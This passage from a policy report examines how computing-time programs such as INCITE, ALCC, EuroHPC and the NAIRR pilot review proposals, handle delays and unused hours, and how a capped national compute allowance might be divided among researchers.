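
An Australian study cited by Wang used the variation among reviewers to simulate how a funder's decisions might have changed with different reviewers. Of the 620 grants that won funding, 59% lost in some of the simulations, though this includes grants that lost in only a few. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications won in every simulation.

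Agreement isn't always low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who scored each proposal for a group of EU research grants, even before they met. This may be because most of the proposals were good, in which case reviewers could all give high scores and still be unable to say which proposal was best.

### Whether scores predict results

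The best-known studies suggest that review scores poorly predict a grant's later success. Wang summarizes one study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants that NIH funded over thirty years. In pairs of grants where only one had led to a paper among the most-cited tenth, that grant had the better review score 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A smaller study of 227 projects at another funder did find a moderate correlation between scores and citations. A systematic review of 105 studies concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor.

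However, most of these studies are seriously flawed because they follow only the winning proposals, and a fair test has to include the rejected ones too. If reviewers had correctly removed the worst four-fifths of the proposals, the rest might be too similar for their scores to predict much.

Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2009), in *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, compared winners with rejected applicants using data from two funders. On average, winners did better than rejected applicants as a whole, but the most distinguished rejected applicants had more citation impact than the winners. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers because it selects the best rejected applicants with hindsight. The results suggest that panels tend to favor stronger applicants but still miss a good number of them.

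Wang also tested review scores on 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have gained 6.6 percentile points in later citations over choosing at random. If it had accepted only 1% more, the gain would have been 10.7 points. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than papers chosen at random, so the average of several reviewers' scores seems to predict citations better than one reviewer's enthusiasm.

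This is decent evidence that scores are informative, even among papers that reviewers disliked. But Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Proposals for computing time are also probably harder for reviewers to judge than finished papers, because they describe results that don't exist yet.

There is also some evidence on whether officials choose better than reviewers, which matters for ALCC. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* found that peer reviewers' recommendations for an NIH fellowship predicted later research success more accurately than the discretionary decisions of NIH staff and leaders did. On the other hand, Wang cites a study of ARPA-E, an energy research agency where program directors, rather than a panel, choose projects. The directors favored proposals that divided the reviewers, and this did not significantly reduce the projects'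 short-term performance. Neither study shows how well officials judge a project's value to a national mission, which is the main reason ALCC has them decide.

### The few studies of computing time

Nobody seems to have compared the later work of researchers who won supercomputing time with that of rejected applicants. Most existing studies concern XSEDE, the National Science Foundation program that preceded ACCESS.

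Wang, von Laszewski and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating the Scientific Impact of XSEDE* that papers from XSEDE and its predecessor received 4.3 times as many citations as the average for their fields. The ratio was 2.9 in physics, 2.3 in chemistry and 30.5 in art. The art figure, based on 62 papers, suggests that the sorting into fields was rough. The comparison with field averages is a larger problem, because XSEDE's users had already persuaded reviewers to give them time, and many would presumably have been well cited anyway.

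Other studies share this weakness. Von Laszewski, Wang and colleagues, in *Peer comparison of XSEDE and NCAR publication data*, made a narrower comparison with papers in the same journals, but this doesn't separate the effect of the computer from its users' ability. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, analysed more than five million papers. In biochemistry and related fields, 5% of papers using both AI and supercomputers were among the most-cited 1%. Bianchini and colleagues caution that stronger researchers may have adopted these tools earlier.

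IRIS (2020), the University of Michigan's institute for research on science, announced plans for a better comparison in February 2020. Its *XSEDE/IRIS Pilot Project* would match teams that used XSEDE with similar teams that didn't. IRIS does not appear to have published the results.

The most convincing study is by Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*. XSEDE's reviewers first recommended the number of hours each project needed, ignoring how many were available. Because demand always exceeded supply, XSEDE then used a formula each quarter to cut the recommendations. Two projects with the same needs could therefore receive different amounts because they applied in different quarters, rather than because reviewers preferred one.

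Across 711 projects, 10% more computing time led to 15% more papers. Researchers with more time also moved toward newer and less popular topics. Their papers received fewer citations but appeared in equally good journals. This makes citations a questionable way to judge allocations, since extra time may lead researchers to do more original work that fewer colleagues are ready to cite.

An older study, *Towards a Scientific Impact Measuring Framework for Large Computing Facilities* (2014), seems to show the opposite. Wang, von Laszewski and colleagues compared 302 XSEDE projects of different sizes and found that papers per hour fell steeply as allocations grew. By their fitted line, a project with ten times as much time produced only about 1.3 times as many papers and 1.4 times as many citations. They suggested that many small projects might produce more than a few large ones.

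Both results can be true. The 2014 study compares small projects with large ones, while Boudou and McKeon ask what happens when a project gets more or less of what it needs. A team that receives only 70% of the hours it needs may be unable to finish its calculation, which could waste much of the time it did receive. If so, a program should be wary of trimming every request to accept more projects, and INCITE's practice of mostly rejecting whole proposals instead of trimming them looks sensible.

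The case for small awards is weaker than it appears from the 2014 figures. Researchers had reported their papers for only about 5% of XSEDE's projects, and counting papers gives a simulation of an entire virus the same weight as a minor technical note. More importantly, none of these studies tests whether reviewers chose the better projects, because they measure only what the awarded computing time produced, not whether the rejected teams would have produced more.

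### Letting applicants judge one another

If a panel's decisions depend partly on luck, a program might do just as well with a method that takes less work. One option is distributed peer review, in which applicants score one another's proposals. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope Time Without Tears*, proposed it for astronomy, where panels of five or six people faced a great deal of paperwork and some colleagues repeatedly avoided serving.

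The UK's AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on national AI computers, now uses distributed peer review. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, last updated in June 2026, requires every applicant to agree to review up to five rival applications within three to four weeks. An applicant who submits reviews late is automatically rejected, however good the proposal.

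Reviewers give each application one to five stars and, ideally, at least 250 words of comments, which the applicant receives unedited. They consider four criteria:

- whether the project fits the call's priorities and would produce credible results
- whether it is ambitious or novel, or would be impossible without this computing
- whether the team has used GPUs before and now needs more of them to make progress
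- whether the team has thought about ethics and responsible research

The third criterion favors people who already have some computing, much as INCITE's demand for measurements does.

Applicants might mark down their rivals. The resource can reject the application of anyone who gives consistently poor or unsupported scores, but it would have trouble catching someone who took one star off the best proposal. Sabotaging five rivals hardly improves anyone's chances in a call with 200 applicants, but it could easily decide the outcome in a call with 15.

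The UK program does not seem to have published an evaluation yet, so the best evidence comes from the allocation of telescope time. This is a close parallel because telescope time is also scarce, free to the winners and impossible to save for later.

In 2014 the Gemini Observatory tried the method on some Canadian-led proposals that its regular committee was also judging. According to *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014), the two rankings were somewhat correlated and agreed on the weakest proposals. The committee's favorites were missing from the trial, and one reason people gave for staying out was that they were confident of getting their time anyway.

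ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, provides a much bigger test. By 2019 it needed 158 panelists, who each read about 100 proposals. Since 2021 it has used distributed review for nearly all proposals, with more than 1,000 people a year each ranking ten proposals from best to worst. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares the two systems using over 20,000 proposals. For a fair comparison, the last two rows of this table use panel scores converted into simulated rankings of ten proposals.

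| Measure | Distributed review | Panels before discussion | Panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order | 56–57% | 56–57% | 63–71% |
| Typical spread of a proposal's ranks | 2.63 places | 2.59 places | 2.40 places |
| Proposals ranked both best and worst | 26% | similar | 17% |

Agreement of 56–57% on the order of a pair is only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. But applicants agreed with one another as often as panelists did before discussion, and averaging ten reviews produced more clear favorites and clear failures than chance would. Other reviewers rated students' written reviews about as highly as those of senior astronomers.

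The method has drawbacks. Reviewers rated 10% of the written reviews as low quality, and since each applicant receives ten, about 65% can expect at least one low-quality review. Panel members also agree more after discussion, though the grant experiments show that this agreement may partly be limited to their own panel. Carpenter and Corvillón did not study whether the chosen proposals led to better astronomy. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either change.

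Distributed review looks like a good choice for programs such as the NAIRR pilot, whose applicants all work with AI and mostly want modest awards. It would suit INCITE less well because the program's 142 proposals for 2026 ranged from nuclear physics to medicine. Some applicants would have few rivals able to understand their work, and those few would have the most to gain from giving it a low score. ALMA itself still sends its largest requests, about 2% of the total, to a panel.

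### Drawing lots among good proposals

A partial lottery is a draw among proposals that reviewers rate as good enough but cannot rank. *Research Funding*, a 2016 article, proposed one for medical grants. It suggested that if a funder could support 10% of applications, reviewers could pick the best 20% to 30% and a computer could then choose randomly among those.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that, in this simple version, a proposal can lose to one that is clearly worse. A funder can reduce this risk by accepting the clear winners, rejecting the clear losers and drawing lots only among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation does this by using a statistical model to estimate how uncertain each proposal's rank is, then drawing lots among those too close to the funding line to separate. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National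 Science Foundation* (2021) describes the model.

Funders have mostly reported on whether people accept lotteries and who wins them:

- New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for a small scheme, which gives NZ$150,000 to about four unconventional projects a year, according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed its applicants, who favored the draw by roughly two to one.
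- In one Swiss fellowship competition, panels used random selection for only 8 of 134 applications. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* notes that some panelists had reservations at first but became more willing over time.
- The British Academy announced in 2023 that the first year of its trial had produced more diverse winners and institutions, according to a reference in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024).

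These are useful findings, but none of them concerns the quality of the research that followed.

Lotteries might also save effort. In a competition, every applicant has a reason to keep polishing their proposal, and most of that work is wasted when few can win. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) presents a model in which a lottery among the best 45% of proposals wastes no more effort than a competition that funds 45%, however few proposals the lottery funds. INCITE already accepts about half of its proposals, so a lottery would save less effort there than at a funder that accepts a tenth.

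The 125 or so proposals for 2026 that INCITE's reviewers considered meritorious would be a natural pool for a lottery. The awards committee could, for example, have chosen the best 40 and drawn the other 35 winners from the remaining 85. But grants in a lottery are often the same size, while INCITE's awards range from a few hundred thousand node-hours to 3 million. One large project drawn by chance could displace several smaller ones, so the committee would need separate draws for different sizes or a limit on how much time any draw could award.

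The best reason to try allocating computing time by lottery may be the evidence it would produce. Only chance would separate the winning teams from the losing ones, so following both groups for five years would provide the comparison that studies of computing time have always lacked.

### AI in writing and reviewing proposals

AI can now help applicants write a fluent proposal in an afternoon, which could overwhelm reviewers with proposals and make good writing a less reliable sign of a good team. There is little published evidence on either effect so far, and apparently none from the programs that award computing time.

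ALMA lets applicants use generative AI tools, which Carpenter and Corvillón say became widely available around the observatory's 2023 round. The number of proposals in their data did not jump afterward. It was 1,707 in 2022, 1,634 in 2023 and 1,595 in 2025. This may not hold for other programs, because ALMA requires every applicant to supply a reviewer, which discourages casual applications. If AI does greatly increase the number of proposals elsewhere, distributed review would help because the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals.

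AI might also help people who write in a second language. But it can't be the main reason proposals led by astronomers in East Asia have risen in ALMA's rankings, because the rise began in 2022, before AI tools were common.

ALMA has used machine learning since 2023 to match proposals to reviewers. The UK's AI Research Resource forbids its reviewers to use generative AI because the proposals are confidential. It is hard to see how the Resource could detect a careful violation, especially among hundreds of busy applicants with a deadline.

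Supercomputing centers can test some of an applicant's technical claims directly, a protection most grant funders lack. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph about why a problem matters, but a center's staff can check on the machine whether the applicant's code runs well on 2,000 nodes. As persuasive writing becomes easier to produce, the technical assessment will probably become a more valuable part of the process.

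### Whether rejecting weak proposals is enough

Defenders of expert review can accept much of this evidence and still argue that review only needs to keep weak or unready projects from wasting time on supercomputers like Frontier, not find the single best proposal.

Reviewers do seem better at identifying weak proposals than at picking the best ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Chance explains some of that gap, because two reviewers will often agree on a refusal when most scores fall below the funding threshold. But the Gemini trial found a similar pattern, and at ALMA reviewers differed least about the lowest-ranked proposals.

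This is a good answer for small awards, such as those in EuroHPC's Benchmark mode and the NAIRR pilot's start-up track, where the main question is whether a project is real and can run.

This is a much weaker answer for INCITE. Its reviewers found that only about 17 of the 142 proposals for 2026 lacked enough merit, yet 67 received no computing time. The technical assessment may have ruled out some of the other 50. The rest lost because someone judged them slightly worse than the winners, and reviewers agree least on that kind of judgment.

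The findings on disagreement among grant reviewers therefore probably apply to computing time too, at least for the question of which science matters most. Disagreement may be even greater for computing time. ALCC and the NAIRR pilot expect applicants to have research funding already, so other reviewers have often removed the weakest ideas, and the remaining ones are harder to rank. INCITE reviewers also have to compare proposals across fields, which most grant panels never do.

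The findings apply poorly to technical assessment, where staff can measure the answers, and to renewals, where reviewers can see whether a team did what it promised. No one seems to have tested how reliable either kind of review is. INCITE could start cheaply by sending 20 of next year's proposals to two separate panels and publishing how often the panels agreed.

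## How long awards take and how much awarded time goes unused

Reviewing proposals takes months, and researchers usually can't start the work until they get an answer. Many winners then use fewer hours than they asked for, or use them late. Programs have tried to fix this by taking back unused hours, which creates other problems.

### From deadline to first use

INCITE, the Department of Energy and EuroHPC publish timetables for their calls, and Dahan and colleagues give the timetable for the NAIRR pilot. The last column of the table shows the longest wait for someone who has an idea the day after a deadline, assuming next year's deadlines fall at about the same time.

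| Route | Deadline | Decision | First use | Wait after just missing a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | June 15, 2026 | November | January 1, 2027 | about 19 months |
| ALCC | January 26, 2026 | by May 31 | July 1, 2026 | about 17 months |
| EuroHPC Regular | March 30 and September 4, 2026 | shortly before first use | within 4 months of the deadline | about 11 months |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | six a year | within the month | within 1 month of the deadline | about 3 months |
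| NAIRR research | none | within 3 months | 1–3 weeks later | under 4 months |
| NAIRR start-up | none | within 2 weeks | after setup | a few weeks |

Review accounts for only part of these waits. Winners in both INCITE and ALCC wait at least a month after the decision because each program starts its projects on a fixed date. Some of this time is useful, since every institution on a winning INCITE team has to sign a user agreement before its researchers get access, but a team that is ready early still has to wait for the start date.

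Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, interviewed people at seven British organizations that run or oversee research computing. They concluded that manual peer review limits how far allocation can expand more than a shortage of hardware does. Operators told them that reviewing allocations takes 60 to 100 person-hours. If that covers a whole round, it is two or three weeks of work for one person, so the labor can't explain a wait of several months. The fixed dates of committee meetings probably explain more of the wait.

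EuroHPC's Large Scale mode for companies takes two weeks, which shows that large awards can be made quickly. However, its industry panel answers a narrower question than INCITE's reviewers do.

### What the wait means for AI research

A wait of just over six months does little harm to a team that simulates turbulence with a program it has been improving for a decade, but AI researchers have more to lose. Allen and Taufer estimate that the computing used to train notable models doubles every five months. If that pace holds, training runs would grow roughly two and a half times between INCITE's June deadline and January 1, and about thirteenfold by the end of 2027. A model that seemed large in the proposal could seem small by the time the researchers publish.

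How much a delay harms a project depends on its research question. A team studying whether a particular model deceives its users may find that few people still use that model by the time the computer is available, while a team developing a general method for testing models can switch to a newer one. Slow allocation programs therefore favor AI projects whose results stay useful for longer, such as data sets, methods and models of physical systems.

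With a multi-year award, a team doesn't have to compete from scratch each year. However, INCITE's reviewers check at renewal whether a project's scope has changed, so a team that revises its plans to keep up with the field may have to justify the changes.

The quickest awards tend to be small. An American university group that needs several hundred thousand GPU-hours next month could ask a center for discretionary time, but has no other obvious public route. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that Britain offer a rapid-access route alongside ordinary review. This seems sensible for modest requests, but a similar route wouldn't help the American group unless the limit were fairly high.

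### Why projects ask for too much and start late

Slow, infrequent awards encourage researchers to ask for more time than they need. In June 2026, an INCITE applicant had to predict how many hours the team would use through the end of 2027. Asking for too few could stop the research halfway, but the team lost nothing by leaving hours unused.

Applicants also expect cuts. In interviews for *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015), one scientist said they asked for 62 million hours and got 50 million. Another asked for 15 million and was initially given 12 million, but eventually got the full 15 million, apparently because the center redistributed time that other projects hadn't used. The second request seems to have been about right, so large requests aren't necessarily padded.

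ALCC caps the size of requests, which limits how far teams can overstate their needs. On Frontier the cap is 2 million node-hours, a tenth of the program's pool there, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. A team that needs 300,000 node-hours can still ask for 600,000, and only a reviewer who understands the calculation can catch that.

Users also pad the time they request for individual jobs. They must set a time limit for each job, and the scheduler stops any job that exceeds it. Zachariadis and colleagues treat the extra time as a kind of insurance. A longer limit reduces the risk of losing work, but the job usually waits longer to start because it is harder to fit into the schedule.

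Projects often start late because people are busy. One scientist in the 2015 interviews said that the number of simulations to run depended on the time needed to manage and analyze them, rather than on the supercomputer's speed. The *2024 Operational Assessment Report* from ALCF, the Argonne center, attributes low use by ALCC projects to programs that weren't ready, changes in priorities and the distraction of other computers.

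As a result, projects use their awards at very different rates. According to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, only 27% of projects at NERSC were on pace on April 1, 2024 to use at least 90% of their GPU awards by the end of the year, while 7% had already used that much. By October 1, 40% were on pace and 24% had already used 90%.

### How much awarded time goes unused

Simakov, White and colleagues (2018), in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, counted 13,226 allocations on National Science Foundation machines from July 2011 to the end of 2016. Researchers never used 4,688 of them, or 35%. Researchers still used 89% of all awarded hours, because the unused allocations were mostly small.

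The largest 1% of awards used 97% of their time, while the smallest quarter used 39% but held less than 1% of all the hours. By these figures, nearly three-quarters of the unused time came from the largest quarter of awards, even though those projects used 91% of their time. Program managers who want to recover time should therefore watch the big projects. An abandoned start-up award at the NAIRR pilot wastes very little time, although another researcher might have wanted it.

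ALCC projects used a much smaller share of their awarded time on Polaris in 2024, 601,600 of 1,304,100 node-hours, or 46%. Of the 12 projects in the 2023–24 round, four used less than 6% of their awards. In one case the department gave a team more time because the original award was too small to be useful, but the extra hours arrived "after the PI [principal investigator, or project leader] had moved on".

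INCITE's 17 projects on Polaris used about 75% of all the time they received, and 11 of them used less than three-quarters of their allocation. Together they used 2.56 million node-hours, above the program's target of 2.5 million, but ALCF gave some of them an extra 900,000 during the year, partly to make sure that the program reached that target.

Polaris's nodes were still in use 94.7% of the time, according to ALCF, because other jobs ran in the unused time. INCITE and ALCC projects that have used up their awards can keep running large jobs at normal priority until they reach 125% of their award. The center also awards far more discretionary time than it expects people to use, and in 2024 they used about a third of it. The main effect of an unused award was therefore to give more hours to projects that already had time, rather than to researchers whose proposals had been rejected.

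Oak Ridge had more idle nodes. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) put utilization at 87% on Frontier and 73% on Summit, not counting outages. Summit had idle nodes even though the center had over-allocated it to keep it busy, so awarding more hours doesn't guarantee that researchers will use them.

### Busy nodes with idle processors

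In these utilization figures, a node counts as busy whenever a job has reserved it, even if its processors are idle. Zachariadis and colleagues call this occupancy and found that operators couldn't say how much useful work the occupied nodes did.

Studies of the chips suggest that the gap is large. In *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs*, Cornelius, Cross and colleagues (2025) examined Polaris in 2024, when its nodes were 94.7% occupied. In about three-quarters of jobs, the GPUs were active for at most half the running time. The four GPUs in a node typically drew about 400 watts in total, which is a quarter of their maximum and twice what they draw when idle.

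The first of these figures counts jobs rather than hours. Most jobs on Polaris are small, but medium and large ones use most of the node-hours, so the share of GPU time wasted could be lower. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and Austin, 2025) found that memory speed rather than arithmetic speed limited 81% of jobs on NERSC's Perlmutter. The processors in such a job spend much of their time waiting for data, however well the user has planned it, so low power use doesn't prove that users are careless.

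Some of the waste looks avoidable. Among Perlmutter jobs that asked for GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, 55% never used more than half of that memory. Use was also low on a university cluster of 319 GPUs, where half of the jobs used less than 5% of the GPU's computing units on average, according to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026). Letting several small jobs share a GPU would recover some of this capacity, but allocation committees can't make that happen by choosing better proposals.

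### How ALCC takes hours back

The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* describes a new schedule for recovering unused time, which ALCC introduced in its 2026–27 round. On November 1, 2026, four months into the year, a project that had used less than 10% of its allocation was due to lose 25% of its unused hours, and one that had used between 10% and 25% was due to lose 15%. On March 1, 2027, a project that has used less than 25% of its allocation will lose half of its unused hours, and one that has used between 25% and 50% will lose a quarter. The recovered hours go back to the program for other projects.

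A team that used its time evenly would be at 34% in November and 67% in March, so these thresholds leave a fair amount of room. Suppose a project with 1 million node-hours on Frontier is well behind schedule:

| Date | Used so far | Taken back | Left to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| November 1, 2026 | 80,000 (8%) | 230,000 | 690,000 |
| March 1, 2027 | 220,000 (22%) | 275,000 | 275,000 |

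The project has lost 505,000 node-hours, just over half its award. This may not harm the project, because it used only 140,000 node-hours between November and March and at that pace would need only another 140,000 by the end of June.

The table shows use as a percentage of the original award, but the department doesn't say whether it calculates use the same way. If it uses the reduced allocation of 770,000, the project is at 29% in March and loses only 137,500. A team this far behind would be wise to ask which figure the department uses.

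The sharp thresholds also give projects an incentive to run jobs even when the results aren't useful. A project with 1 million node-hours would lose about 225,000 if it had used 9.9% by November 1, but about 135,000 if it had used 10.1%. Running any job on 2,000 nodes for an hour would cover that 0.2% difference and save about 90,000 node-hours.

Under EuroHPC's rule, as LUMI (2026) applies it, a Regular or Extreme Scale project that has used 40% or less of its award after six months has the total cut to 60%. A project awarded 1 million node-hours would lose 400,000 if it had used 390,000 by then, but none if it had used 410,000. Companies in the industrial modes are exempt, as are AI for Science projects, whose awards end after six months.

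For INCITE projects at Argonne, ALCF's *Pullback Policy* sets only maximum cuts, which rise from 15% of the unused balance in May to 75% in September. Staff discuss each case with the project's leader before making a cut. This takes more work, but it removes the incentive to run pointless jobs just before the deadline.

### Projects whose work is naturally uneven

Users can reasonably object that these rules treat slow use as a sign of waste, when many projects need most of their time at the end. An AI team might spend four months preparing data and running small tests before a single training run of 800,000 node-hours. If it had the same award as the project in the table and had used the same 80,000 by November, it would have 690,000 left under these rules. It could no longer finish the run, and an unfinished run may be of little use.

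ALCC emails project leaders two weeks before it reduces their allocation, and they can request an exemption up to one week before the reduction. Officials decide each request separately. A team that knows its work will be uneven would do better to say so at the start than to wait for the email, which leaves one week to make the request.

Other centers let projects declare their plans in advance. Sigma2, which manages Norway's national research computers, assumes steady use unless a project says otherwise, and warns that saving hours for the end of the period will be difficult (*Reporting of underusage*). NERSC bases its reductions on the quarterly estimates in each proposal, but exempts ALCC projects because they have their own rules. Two teams on Perlmutter could therefore use their time the same way but lose different amounts.

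Users of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) had increasingly asked for allocations that varied by quarter. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* gives an example of how a project's quarterly plan affects how much time it loses. Two projects each have 100,000 units of computing time, and each uses 9,000 in the first quarter, 20,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third. The first project planned to use 25,000 every quarter, so it reaches only 36% of its plan in the first quarter and loses 13,750 units. The second planned to use 10,000 in the first quarter and 30,000 in each of the others, and it loses nothing.

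Using applicants' own estimates of when they will use their hours seems fairer than ALCC's fixed thresholds, and applicants can supply the estimates with little effort. But everyone has a reason to put most of their hours at the end of the year, when no one can take them back, and the machine couldn't supply them all at once. NERSC therefore checks the combined estimates for the whole center and, if too many hours fall in one quarter, works with users and program managers early in the year to spread them out.

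## Running researchers' share of a capped national compute allowance

No compute cap appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. The laws that come closest require developers of powerful models to disclose information and take precautions. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP generally have to assess and reduce the models' risks, but may still train them. US officials considered licensing exports of AI chips by quantity, with lighter requirements for orders of fewer than 1,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. They withdrew the plan before issuing it, according to Fudan University.

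Proposals for stricter limits are now common, and some come from inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause but calls for legislation that would slow the most advanced development.

### What the proposals offer researchers

Most proposed treaties limit the size of a single training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls that would block runs above a critical size.

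The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that AI could cause human extinction, has written a much more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP.

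A limit on each training run doesn't by itself create a national allowance to divide. Ten thousand teams could each train a model with 10²¹ FLOP without reducing the amount the others could use. Only teams that wanted to exceed the limit would need an exception. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, but they don't reserve any computing for research.

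The rules would also restrict some AI research whatever its size, and runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved techniques. INCITE asks its reviewers how original a project is, but inspectors enforcing these rules would have to refuse a run if its method was too new to be on the approved list.

Some recent American proposals would instead limit how each company divides its own computing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes shifting computing away from research that makes models more capable. It estimates that capping that research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI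 rapidly improves AI, by a year.

State senator Josh Becker introduced a similar proposal in California on December 7, 2026. His bill would cap the computing that large developers use to build more capable systems, and a state agency could also require them to reserve a minimum share for reducing risk, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Proposals like these reserve computing for safety research inside the companies, so a university would benefit only from what the companies published.

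In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Rodriguez and Cox write in a summary of the plan that each country would regulate its own companies, so a country could presumably reserve a share of its compute allowance for its researchers. However, the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures, and dividing a national allowance would require one.

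*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and lists 34 kinds of measures, from satellite surveillance to developer licenses. Four of the eight agreements would require an authority to approve training runs in advance. None of the 34 measures reserves a share of compute for public research, but the survey covers only enforcement, so it could have missed such a provision.

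None of these proposals appears to use a merit-review program to divide researchers' share, so the analysis below is the author's own, based on how INCITE, ALCC, EuroHPC and the NAIRR pilot work now.

### Hours on a public machine and permission to compute

Today's programs mostly ration hours on publicly owned machines. Under a quota, researchers would need an allocation to compute anywhere, including on their university's own cluster or on chips rented from a cloud company.

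A refusal would be much more serious under a capped allowance than it is at INCITE, where a rejected team keeps whatever computers it already had. A team that failed to get a quota might have to switch off chips that its university had already bought.

A team with permission to use compute also needs chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing. If American chips are about as powerful as the average, that share is about 15 million chips. Allocating 1% of it to public science would cover about 150,000 chips, roughly a hundred times the number of H100-class GPUs on the NAIRR pilot's list of federally supported systems.

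Researchers could not use most of this share unless someone also gave them chips. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 150,000 would cost nearly $5 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. Researchers without chips would be tempted to trade their unused share to companies that had chips but had used up their own quota.

The simplest solution would be to confine the share to public supercomputers. Awarding hours would then also grant permission to use them, and INCITE could continue much as it does now. But universities own many smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would prohibit groups of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed that limit, and three of Frontier's 9,856 nodes would exceed it because of their memory.

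### From node-hours to FLOP

The programs award hours, while most proposed limits are in FLOP. An award's total FLOP is its node-hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour, the node's peak FLOP per second, and the fraction of that peak the software achieves.

Each Frontier node has four accelerators that can each perform up to 383 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the node's peak rate is about 1.53 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is consistent with Frontier's score on the mixed-precision test, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ per node. A training run that achieves 35% of the peak would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 1 million node-hours.

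The table applies the same rate to the limits Scher and colleagues proposed and to their estimates for two models from 2025. The GPT-4 figure comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

| Limit or model | FLOP | Frontier node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' approval required | 10²² | 5,200 |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 52,000 |
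| Ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 520,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 million |
| EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | 5.2 million |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10.4 million |

A million node-hours would therefore cover about half of DeepSeek-R1's training, a fifth of the EU threshold, or a tenth of GPT-4's training. The leading models of 2026 have almost certainly used far more computing than GPT-4, though their developers rarely publish figures.

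Whether the limit would affect academic researchers depends on how high it is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that regulating frontier training runs means regulating the largest technology companies, because no academic group could raise the money for one. This is reasonable for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. INCITE's largest 2026 award on any single machine was 3 million node-hours, so no team could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP on Frontier with an INCITE award. The argument fails for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a team that used all of the median Frontier award, 700,000 node-hours, on one training run could exceed it.

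The conversion is only approximate. Pei Zhang's turbulence project at Oak Ridge, for instance, reported a speed that works out to between 9% and 18% of Frontier's peak. At that rate, a million node-hours would provide 0.5 to 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter to a half of the figure above. An allocation program could avoid arguments about efficiency by charging every project at the peak rate, so that a million node-hours would count as 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That rule would be easy to check and hard to cheat, but it would charge slow code for several times as much training as it had done.

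### Deciding how large the share should be

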